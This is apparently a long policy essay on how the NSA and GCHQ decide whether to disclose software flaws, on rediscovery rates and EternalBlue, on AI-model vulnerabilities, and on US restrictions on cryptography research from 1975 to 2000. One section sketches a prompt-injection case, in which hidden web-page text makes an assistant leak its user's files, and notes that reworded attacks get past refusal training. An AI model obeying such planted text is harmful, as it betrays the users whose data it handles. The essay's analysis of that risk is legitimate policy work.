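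The NSA's reported 91% disclosure rate does not show how many flaws it kept, since 9% of 100 is nine and 9% of 2,000 is 180. A minor bug in an obscure program counts as much as a way into every Windows computer, so an agency could disclose hundreds of flaws that are no use to spies, keep the 20 most useful and still report a high rate. The NSA also did not say when it disclosed the flaws. If it used one for four years and then told the vendor, that flaw would still count towards the 91%.

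### GCHQ's version

GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities, which Tech Monitor quotes at length, on 29 November 2018, a year after the American charter. GCHQ also discloses flaws by default and requires "a clear and overriding national security benefit" to keep one. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each case first. An Equity Board is the next stage. An oversight committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and advises on cases the board refers to it.

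GCHQ's criteria resemble the American ones. Officials ask how much they rely on the flaw for intelligence, how likely someone else is to find or exploit it, what damage could follow, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch.

The clearest difference between the British and American processes is in who decides. Other British departments join the Equity Board "as required", whereas seven American departments have permanent seats. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed the British process's publication but objected that the people deciding came almost exclusively from the intelligence community. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the principles were "pretty much the same" in both countries but that Britain's process did not involve the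 rest of government in the same way. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC, which gives defenders some protection, though the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

Britain does better than the United States on outside inspection. GCHQ's director invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, to examine the process, and regulations gave that oversight a legal basis on 8 December 2022. The commissioner's staff can therefore read the decisions, which no outsider can do under the American charter.

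In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, IPCO said that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time" and recommended better oversight by ministers. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the equities process among the duties the office has taken on since 2017 without extra funding. The Home Office then cut the office's budget by about 4% for 2025/26.

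The public still sees very little of these decisions. The Record describes a parliamentary report on an incident in late 2022 in which GCHQ concluded that its equities process left it "no option" but to act on an unacceptable cyber risk. The report uses asterisks in place of the details of the risk and what GCHQ did about it.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Both processes call for officials to estimate the chance of rediscovery. Two American teams published estimates in 2017 that differed by a factor of about three.

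Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, obtained data on more than 200 flaws and their exploits, the programs or techniques that use a flaw to attack. The data ran from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private vulnerability research group that RAND did not name, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Almost 40% of the flaws were still publicly unknown when Ablon and Bogart checked. According to CyberScoop, they found a 5.7% chance per year that someone else would discover and disclose a secret flaw.

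The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before disclosure, but their lifespans varied widely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. An agency that keeps a flaw does not know how long that flaw will last.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records instead. They collected more than 4,300 flaws, mainly from the bug trackers of widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android operating system. They then counted how often a second person reported the same flaw. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* gives the main results:

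| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Source of flaws | One private group's collection | Vendors' and projects' records |
| Number | More than 200 | More than 4,300 |
| What counted as rediscovery | Someone else found and disclosed it | Someone else reported it too |
| Rate within a year | 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

For Android, Herr and colleagues found a rate of 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

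Much of the gap comes from the data each team had. People who report bugs to Chrome often use similar tools, look in the same places and compete for the same rewards, so they are more likely to find the same bugs. RAND's suppliers had an incentive to look for flaws that others would miss, since an exploit loses its value once the vendor patches the flaw. The period examined also matters, as Ablon and Herr discussed on a joint panel, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). RAND's collision rate was below 1% for 90 days and about 40% for the full 14 years.

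A spy agency's collection of flaws probably looks more like RAND's. But RAND's rediscovery rate is too low as a measure of danger, because it misses flaws that another intelligence service found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues' method misses them too, because it relies on bug reports, which spies do not file. Their boldest claim was that the rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in attacks each year. That claim is much weaker than the rates themselves, because it depends on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA holds.

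RAND's release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), suggested that keeping some flaws could be reasonable, because disclosing a flaw that an adversary does not know about mainly helps the adversary protect itself. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* went further, arguing that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the flaws the NSA has stockpiled.

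That conclusion looks weaker when an agency holds many flaws. If it keeps 50, then at RAND's rate other people will find and disclose about three of them within a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%. At Herr and colleagues' rate, the expected number is eight to ten. Even if each of a board's 50 decisions is sensible, someone else will almost certainly find at least one of the flaws and could use it to attack the public. The British inspectors asked about this aggregate risk.

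### EternalBlue

Neither team measured theft, which caused the best-known disaster, involving an NSA exploit called EternalBlue. The NSA built it after finding a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files over a network. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years, and one called the intelligence it produced "unreal". They also said officials had discussed whether it was too dangerous to keep.

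In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced that they had NSA tools and began to release some of them. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. The Cipher Brief dates the reported warning to a month before the attack that followed, but the warning must have come earlier if it led to the patch.

On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a worm that spread between computers using EternalBlue, encrypted their files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 hospital and other trusts, and staff had to turn patients away. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called on governments to "report vulnerabilities to vendors, rather than stockpile,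 sell, or exploit them", according to Tech Monitor.

A patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, as the NSA's defenders can point out. Many victims had not installed it, and some ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported. But a warning in 2012 would have given users five years to act instead of two months, and by 2017 many of the vulnerable computers would have been patched or thrown away.

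Theft also differs from rediscovery in scale. If an agency holds 50 flaws and other people find three, the other 47 remain secret. A thief who copies the collection gets all 50 at once, with working exploits and perhaps instructions. GCHQ's published criteria cover whether someone else might discover or exploit a flaw, but do not separately cover how well the agency can guard it. Officials should estimate the risks of theft and rediscovery separately, and should know in advance which vendors they would call if the whole collection were stolen.

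### When the flaw is in an AI model

The equities processes are based on three assumptions, any of which may be false for an AI model: the product has a vendor, the vendor can write a patch, and the patch removes the flaw.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds text that, when hidden in a web page, makes one company's assistant disclose its user's files in 60 of 100 attempts. The same text works in 20 of 100 attempts on a rival's assistant and in five of 100 on an open-weight model. This could arguably count as one flaw or three. If the first company trains its model to refuse that exact text, a small change in wording may make the attack work again.

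Keeping a flaw secret is often a mistake even when the vendor is unlikely to patch it. A company that cannot fix the model can still stop the assistant from opening files and web pages in the same session, and a ministry can turn the feature off. The charter's criteria include the likelihood of a patch, and a low likelihood seems to favour keeping the flaw. Both governments' criteria also cover these other protections, but officials used to patches may give them too little weight.

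The charter's exclusions are more worrying. Because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, a lawyer could describe hidden instructions as misuse of an ordinary feature, or as proof that the product has no security by design. Either description would exempt the attack from the process, so the agency could keep it secret without asking anyone. The test of whether a flaw is publicly known creates a similar problem, because prompt injection is well known in the field but almost nobody may know the wording that currently works against a particular assistant.

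It is also unclear whom to tell. The company that trained the model is an obvious choice, but a hospital, for example, may have built its own assistant on top of that model, and a third company may supply the software that connects it to patient records. Any of them might be best placed to stop the attack. The developer of an open-weight model may have no list of the people who downloaded it. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a report sent to one company may reach only that company.

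The value of secrecy also depends on the type of model. A company that runs its own model may replace it within months and remove the flaw by accident, so a spy agency could be guarding a flaw it can no longer use. An old open-weight model doesn't change, so the agency and anyone who rediscovers the flaw can use it for as long as the target keeps the model.

### What section 710 would require

The Senate Intelligence Committee addressed some of this in section 710 of S. 4615, the 2026 bill that would also create the NSA test-bed. The section defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert an AI system's privacy, integrity or availability without authorisation. Its examples include poisoning, model theft and attacks on a model's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms". Jailbreaks therefore seem to count, although a paying user who jailbreaks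 a model may not be a "third party".

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the NSA's director would have to evaluate whether the existing process "sufficiently accommodates" AI flaws. The director would also have to report to the congressional intelligence committees on how the process applies to these flaws. The report would have to consider whether reviewing them would lead to too many vendor notifications and, if so, how the government could manage the number.

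The director would have to create a procedure for AI flaws only after concluding both that the existing process does not adequately handle flaws found by the intelligence agencies and that these flaws raise public interest considerations that merit review. The director would then have 30 days to create the procedure.

A separate briefing, also due within 90 days, would cover flaws that AI systems find in other software. The director would have to tell the committees how many such flaws there are, how they affect the equities process, and whether faster discovery by outsiders "materially alters the equity of disclosure", meaning whether it weakens the case for keeping flaws secret.

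The section would not require the government to disclose any flaws or produce an unclassified report, although the bill does require such a report elsewhere. The director would have to consult the heads of the CIA and the FBI, but could choose whether to consult anyone else. The NIST centre, which tests commercial models and has contacts with their developers, would have no guaranteed role. The duty to create a new procedure covers only flaws found by the intelligence agencies, so it would not apply to flaws found by NIST's scientists.

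The evaluation would still be useful. Congress could improve it by requiring the director to say whether prompt injection and jailbreaks fall under the charter's exclusions, and by adding NIST and the Commerce Department to the list of people to consult. The committee's concern about volume is reasonable, since AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. The new procedure could group flaws by cause, so that many wordings of one attack would lead to one decision and one warning to each affected company.

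### AI as the discoverer

AI models now find software flaws quickly enough to put the 2017 rediscovery rates in doubt. In *After the Flood* (2026), Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues that an AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities demands changes to the process for keeping flaws for offensive use. In *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, Kovacs (2026) reports Google's analysis of recent discoveries, which found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution. Such flaws let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer from a distance, which is why both spy agencies and criminals prize them.

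Google's result concerns the kind of flaw that AI finds, and does not show how often two searchers find the same one. In theory, AI could make such shared discoveries more or less common. If software contains a vast number of flaws, two AI systems may search for months and rarely find the same one. But attackers and defenders often use the same few models on the same popular programs, which should make them more likely to find the same flaws. Two AI companies have separately discovered cryptographic weaknesses this year, but two cases are too few to establish a rate. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the concern that faster discovery will leave governments with fewer usable flaws.

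If other people find a secret flaw at a rate of 20% a year, the top of Herr and colleagues' range, it has an even chance of staying secret for about three years. If AI let them search ten times as fast, that period would fall to less than four months, and the chance that someone found the flaw before the board's first annual review would be 89%. Even at RAND's rate, the chance of discovery within a year would rise from 5.7% to 44%. The tenfold increase is only an assumption, but yearly reviews make sense only if flaws usually stay secret for years.

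Defenders are also losing time. RAND found that skilled researchers typically took 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken through AISI's Zero Energy network in hours. That was a different task, but a vendor would be unwise to count on having three weeks. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process driven by people and trust, however fast AI finds flaws and creates exploits. Someone still has to confirm that a report is real, write a fix that does not break anything else and persuade customers to install it.

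In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to speed up the discovery, ranking and patching of flaws found by AI (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Without that help, a vendor that receives 500 reports in a week may spend days on minor flaws before it gets to the worst one.

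Gold Eagle also makes it harder to keep flaws secret. Once it reports a flaw to the vendor, the charter treats the flaw as publicly known, so the NSA loses it without a board vote, even if the agency is already using it. NSA officials may be tempted to ask Gold Eagle not to search certain programs, but such a request could reveal which programs contain the NSA's secret flaws. It would be safer to let Gold Eagle search everything and have the board review the flaws being kept secret every three months, starting with those in programs that a current AI model can search cheaply. The NSA could run such a model on each program itself. If the model found the secret flaw within a few days, the board should assume that others soon will too, and should tell the vendor.

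## Restricting research the state does not own: cryptography from 1975 to 2000

A government can keep a flaw secret if its own staff found it, but it has much less control over what a university professor discovers. American officials spent about 25 years testing how much control they had over cryptography, the science of codes. In the early 1970s, the NSA, GCHQ and similar agencies did the most advanced work. By 2000, anyone with an internet connection could download strong encryption software, and the US government had largely stopped trying to prevent it.

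The dispute grew out of the difficulty of sharing secret keys. People who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a key first, which an embassy could arrange by courier but thousands of strangers on a computer network could not. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, now called public-key cryptography, that lets two strangers agree on a secret key even while others listen.

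It works like this with small numbers. Everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly chooses 6, calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, 8. Bob secretly chooses 15, does the same and announces 19. Alice then calculates 19⁶ and Bob calculates 8¹⁵. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper has heard 5, 23, 8 and 19 but needs one of the secret numbers to calculate the key. Finding one is easy here, but seemed hopeless with numbers hundreds of digits long.

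The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material. But it had regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was organising a conference where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing research on codes could break arms export rules, which covered encryption devices and technical data about them. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal Science discovered where he worked. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

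Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who thought publication was legal but could not be sure a court would agree. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz said that Stanford would defend him but "can't go to jail for you". Schwartz also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. At the conference in October, the two students stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and the government took no action.

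The Justice Department privately agreed with much of the researchers' case. In May 1978 it advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. It thought a narrower system of review before publication might be lawful if it had precise rules and proper safeguards. The department never released this opinion, and for almost two years researchers worried about rules that the government's own lawyers considered partly invalid. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations made the opinion public in February 1980, and the full committee's report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) discusses it at length.

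Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director the week of Meyer's letter, disagreed with the opinion and told the subcommittee that the opinion did not bind his agency. He cited an appeals court decision upholding export controls on missile data. The Justice Department had already considered that decision in August 1978 and concluded that blueprints for military equipment were different from cryptographic ideas.

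### Two secrecy orders

The NSA had a stronger legal basis for restricting research when an inventor applied for a patent. On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented. He could discuss it only with agents of the US government, and faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone else. The order did not explain how the device threatened national security or how long the restriction would last.

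Davida could not easily have obeyed the order. He learned of it by telephone while students in his office listened. His department's secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who had asked for it, and he had described some of the work in a grant proposal. The order also required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues. He worried about having to prove that he had not leaked the report.

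The university's chancellor protested, newspapers picked up the story, and the patent office withdrew the order in June. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print. He added that the NSA would never have sought one if Davida had written up the work for a journal. He meant this to reassure academics, but it also showed how poorly the patent system protected secrets, since Davida could have given the same information to every foreign government by writing an article.

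At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. The device would have cost about $100, and Reason's *Data Privacy* describes it as offering moderately high security for citizens' band and marine radio. According to Time, the inventors had refused NSA officials' offers of research contracts and then consulting work.

NSA officials disagreed about the secrecy order. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the agency's own account. The research directorate and the officials responsible for protecting American communications both opposed secrecy, and one senior official pointed out that many similar systems were already public. The operations directorate, which collected intelligence, wanted the order. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". The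 patent office lifted the order in October 1978 after Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Inman later complained that the affair had given the scrambler excellent publicity.

The NSA then required a board of its most senior staff to approve any request for a secrecy order, and by 1980 it had only seven in force. But other parts of the government could still make the same mistake. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes a later order on work by three Israeli computer scientists, who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already presented the result at conferences. The government lifted the order after powerful people intervened.

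### Paying for research, and controlling it

The NSA could also try to influence which research received public money. In 1975 a researcher who worked with the NSA told an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian funder of basic research, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The official stopped making new grants in the field while the NSF's lawyers checked the claim. Within a week they reported that they could find no such law.

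Two NSA officials visited the foundation in April 1977 and again suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control. When the NSF staff said they knew of no directive covering research, one visitor said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to let NSA experts review proposals but would not accept secret objections, which one official summarised as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later the NSA wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grants. The foundation had not agreed to this, as its division head noted in an internal memo.

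This arrangement broke down in August 1980 over a proposal from Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, a widely used public-key system. The foundation told him that it would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Inman phoned to say that the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

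Inman told *Science* that Adleman's proposal simply looked like a good one to start the NSA's own grant programme with. But according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an appendix to the Corson panel's report, the NSA had decided that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. Both reasons may have been true, but the second makes Adleman's suspicion look reasonable.

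The foundation approved his grant in December 1980. The terms required him to let the foundation review anything that might need classifying before he published it, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording in a grant for Ronald Rivest, another of RSA's inventors, and negotiated until September 1981 to get different terms.

The NSA had earlier reviewed and approved the proposal for the NSF grant that later paid for Rivest's work on RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the agency's historian complained that the proposal's wording was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". A funder that wants to stop dangerous basic research has to recognise it before the work is done, and the best-informed reviewers in the country had failed to do so.

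### Inman's case for limits

Inman broke with the NSA's tradition of silence to argue publicly for some restrictions. He gave Science an interview in 1978, and in a speech the following January he identified two dangers. Foreign governments might read about a way to break codes, realise that their own codes were weak and replace them, and the NSA would lose intelligence. Outsiders might also independently discover and publish a principle on which American code machines relied.

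The second danger was serious because code machines stay in use for decades. Wallerstein noted that some American equipment still in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing new systems to last until 2030. The armed forces might need years to replace every machine on their ships and in their embassies.

Inman proposed fairly strict conditions for any limits on publication within the United States. He thought the limits should cover only a small core of critical information, under rules as clear as secrecy allowed. The government should have to justify each restriction to a court, perhaps a special one, and compensate anyone who lost money as a result. These conditions would have given researchers more protection than the patent system did.

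But he could not show the public why restrictions were necessary. He said that members of a congressional intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication caused a loss, but that he could not describe them. He also testified that the government had already examined every new idea from outside researchers, usually some years earlier. If so, another country's code agency might have examined them too, in which case a ban on American papers would have protected less than he hoped.

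Davida answered that nobody could restrict applications while leaving theory free, because programmers could use the new microprocessors to turn an abstract procedure into a working code machine almost overnight. Hellman thought that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security, because the economy was coming to depend on computers.

Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. According to the NSA's history, his bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom, so Inman had to rely on persuasion instead.

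### The voluntary scheme

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They first met in March 1980. None of the outside members sought a clearance, so they could not examine the evidence of harm. In May the group still voted 7 to 1 to consider restraints on publication, without yet deciding whether they were desirable. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few of the members knew much about cryptology.

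The group rejected a compulsory system, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Its final report, which computer scientists could read in Denning (1981), in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, recommended a trial of voluntary review. Wallerstein describes how this was to work:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see.
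2. Authors would send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
3. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. Authors and journals could ignore the result, or decline to take part at all.

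By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought two had implications for national security, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Wallerstein does not describe the changes, so readers cannot tell from his account whether they withheld anything useful to foreign readers. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so many researchers were probably willing to cooperate. But the sample was self-selected, because authors who expected trouble could choose not to submit their papers.

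Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that the NSA could not separate basic research from knowledge with direct uses. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA might cite the report as evidence that academics accepted the need for controls. Compulsory review of research papers never followed, so his main prediction was wrong, but his objection about basic research was sound.

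The NSA also had doubts. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, might get past its review. Authors sent their papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time, so the journal's reviewers could read about a breakthrough before the NSA had finished reviewing the paper.

In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by Merkle, who by then worked there, after the NSA objected. But the NSA could not control everyone who had seen the paper, and a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

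The scheme lasted for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography multiplied. Banks, software companies and telephone networks needed it, and researchers in other countries had no reason to send their papers to an American intelligence agency. A writer in the March 1994 issue of NSA's secret in-house magazine, *CRYPTOLOG 126*, remarked on the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency. Wallerstein had warned that the scheme suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and an agency able to understand every paper, but AI security has always been a larger field than that.

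### GCHQ's unused lead

Staff at GCHQ thought of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. James Ellis, an engineer there, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found essentially the method that later became RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson devised the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

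Secrecy kept Britain and the allies it had told two to six years ahead of the public, but they seem to have done little with that lead. Computers of the early 1970s were slow, and GCHQ already had couriers and other ways to distribute keys, so its users could manage without the discovery. Outsiders needed it more urgently. Companies used it to let customers send credit card numbers over the internet, and Diffie and Hellman saw that it could also produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis reportedly told him that outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

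The last 20 years of silence appear to have protected little. Scientific American had described RSA in August 1977, and the inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report. GCHQ may have wanted to hide how far ahead it had been, but the method itself was already public. The silence also deprived Ellis of public credit in his lifetime, which is a disadvantage for an agency trying to recruit people like him.

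### IBM, the NSA and the DES cipher

The second case supports secrecy more strongly than the first. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and banks then used widely. By 1974 IBM's designers had discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA already knew about.

The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks at how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences turn up more often than others, and with enough pairs the pattern reveals parts of the key. DES scrambles messages using substitution tables called S-boxes. IBM chose tables that made such patterns rare and, at the NSA's request, did not explain its choice.

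Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published the attack in 1990. They later showed that it could in theory break the full DES, but only if the target encrypted about 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker, more than a million gigabytes of text. Other ciphers were far easier to break, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had published in 1987. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that his team had known of the attack and had strengthened DES against it.

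| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA method | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| The key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |

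For those 16 years the NSA could use a powerful attack that most other people did not know about, while DES users were protected against it. This is roughly what an agency hopes for when it keeps a flaw secret and quietly protects its own side. People who relied on FEAL and other ciphers designed without this knowledge were left vulnerable to the attack, and some of them were in allied countries.

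The silence also led outsiders to distrust honest help. They could see that IBM had chosen the S-boxes by unexplained rules after talking to the NSA, and many suspected a hidden weakness. The agency had in fact weakened DES in another way. Corrigan-Gibbs found from declassified documents that it had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they had compromised on 56. In his 1979 speech, Inman had called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it.

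Each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possibility. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. With the same speed and luck, it would have taken about 13 minutes to find a 48-bit key and 20 months to find a 64-bit one. Hellman and Diffie had campaigned against the short key in the 1970s and lost. They had identified the cipher's main weakness from public information, but their suspicions about the S-boxes were wrong because they did not have the secret explanation.

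### From papers to products

By the 1990s the government had mostly stopped trying to control papers and concentrated on products. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally needed a licence to export it, and the easiest way to get one was to limit keys to 40 bits. American software companies therefore had to produce two versions of a product or sell everyone the weaker version. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using computers he could use at work.

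Officials also tried to keep keys to the encryption that the public would use. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called a voluntary programme for telephone security (ACM, 1994). Manufacturers would install the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give their halves to investigators with legal authority.

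At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified it and contained the key for that call, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who was testing a related device, realised that 16 bits allow only 65,536 values. He could find a block that passed the check in about 40 minutes by trying random ones. The chip would then encrypt the conversation normally, but investigators could not get the chip's identity or the key from the block.

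The government had let five outside cryptographers inspect Skipjack in secret, and they had found no weakness in it. The flaw Blaze found was in the system around the cipher. A small cleared panel can answer the question it is given, but it is a poor substitute for letting anyone examine the whole product. Buyers had other reasons to reject Clipper. Few foreign customers wanted a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and the administration eventually abandoned Clipper. The National Research Council's panel wanted the government to relax its export controls in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*.

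The controls also covered source code, which raised the constitutional question from 1978 again. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and then that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeals court panel agreed 2–1 in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

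The full appeals court never reheard Bernstein's case. In January 2000 the government changed its rules to allow exports of most commercial encryption after a single review, and of publicly available source code after a simple notice. Bernstein's victory therefore left no binding appeals court precedent, and lawyers can still argue about how far the First Amendment protects technical publication. The lawsuit added to the pressure for new rules, but software companies' loss of foreign sales probably mattered at least as much.

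### What the restrictions achieved

Inman had expected foreign governments to adopt the new methods quickly. In the late 1970s an internal NSA panel told him that the damage was already serious enough to require action. Decades later he told Corrigan-Gibbs that the methods had spread much more slowly than he had feared, with less dramatic consequences for national security. He said there was a supply of strong encryption but "no demand for it" outside governments. Hellman added that people who did use it often made mistakes that an intelligence agency could exploit.

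This is the best available evidence on the harm, but it is one official's recollection, and he could not describe what the NSA had failed to read. The restrictions may also have contributed to the slow spread he described. Export controls in particular probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, which would have preserved some intelligence. They did much less to stop ideas from spreading. No important result in public cryptography from this period is known to have stayed secret because of the voluntary scheme or a secrecy order on a private inventor, though a result that was completely suppressed would still be unknown.

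The harm from the restrictions is a little easier to trace. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that 1990s export rules had encouraged, and that attackers could force modern browsers to use them. Inman came to agree with Hellman. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly outsiders could provide encryption good enough to protect companies as well as the government.

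The NSA's later conduct made its advice harder to accept. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a way to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had deliberately influenced the standard, and NIST withdrew the method. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, says the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards. The NSA had earlier asked outsiders to trust unexplained choices in DES that made the S-boxes stronger, but the unexplained choices in Dual_EC appear to have been a deliberate back door. Engineers could not tell the two cases apart from the agency's assurances alone.

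An agency that wants to restrain outside research could make its case easier to judge later by writing down what harm it expects, by when and in which countries, and giving the prediction to a cleared overseer to check after five years. The NSA's forecast from the 1970s was tested publicly only because a retired director agreed to talk to an alumni magazine.

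## Asking AI companies to pause code-breaking research

In autumn 2026, according to several news reports, the NSA asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. The agency had worried about a few dozen academics in the 1970s, but now it faced companies whose unreleased models could do new mathematics. The companies and the government have confirmed that AI research found weaknesses, but only anonymous sources have described the pause.

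### What post-quantum cryptography is

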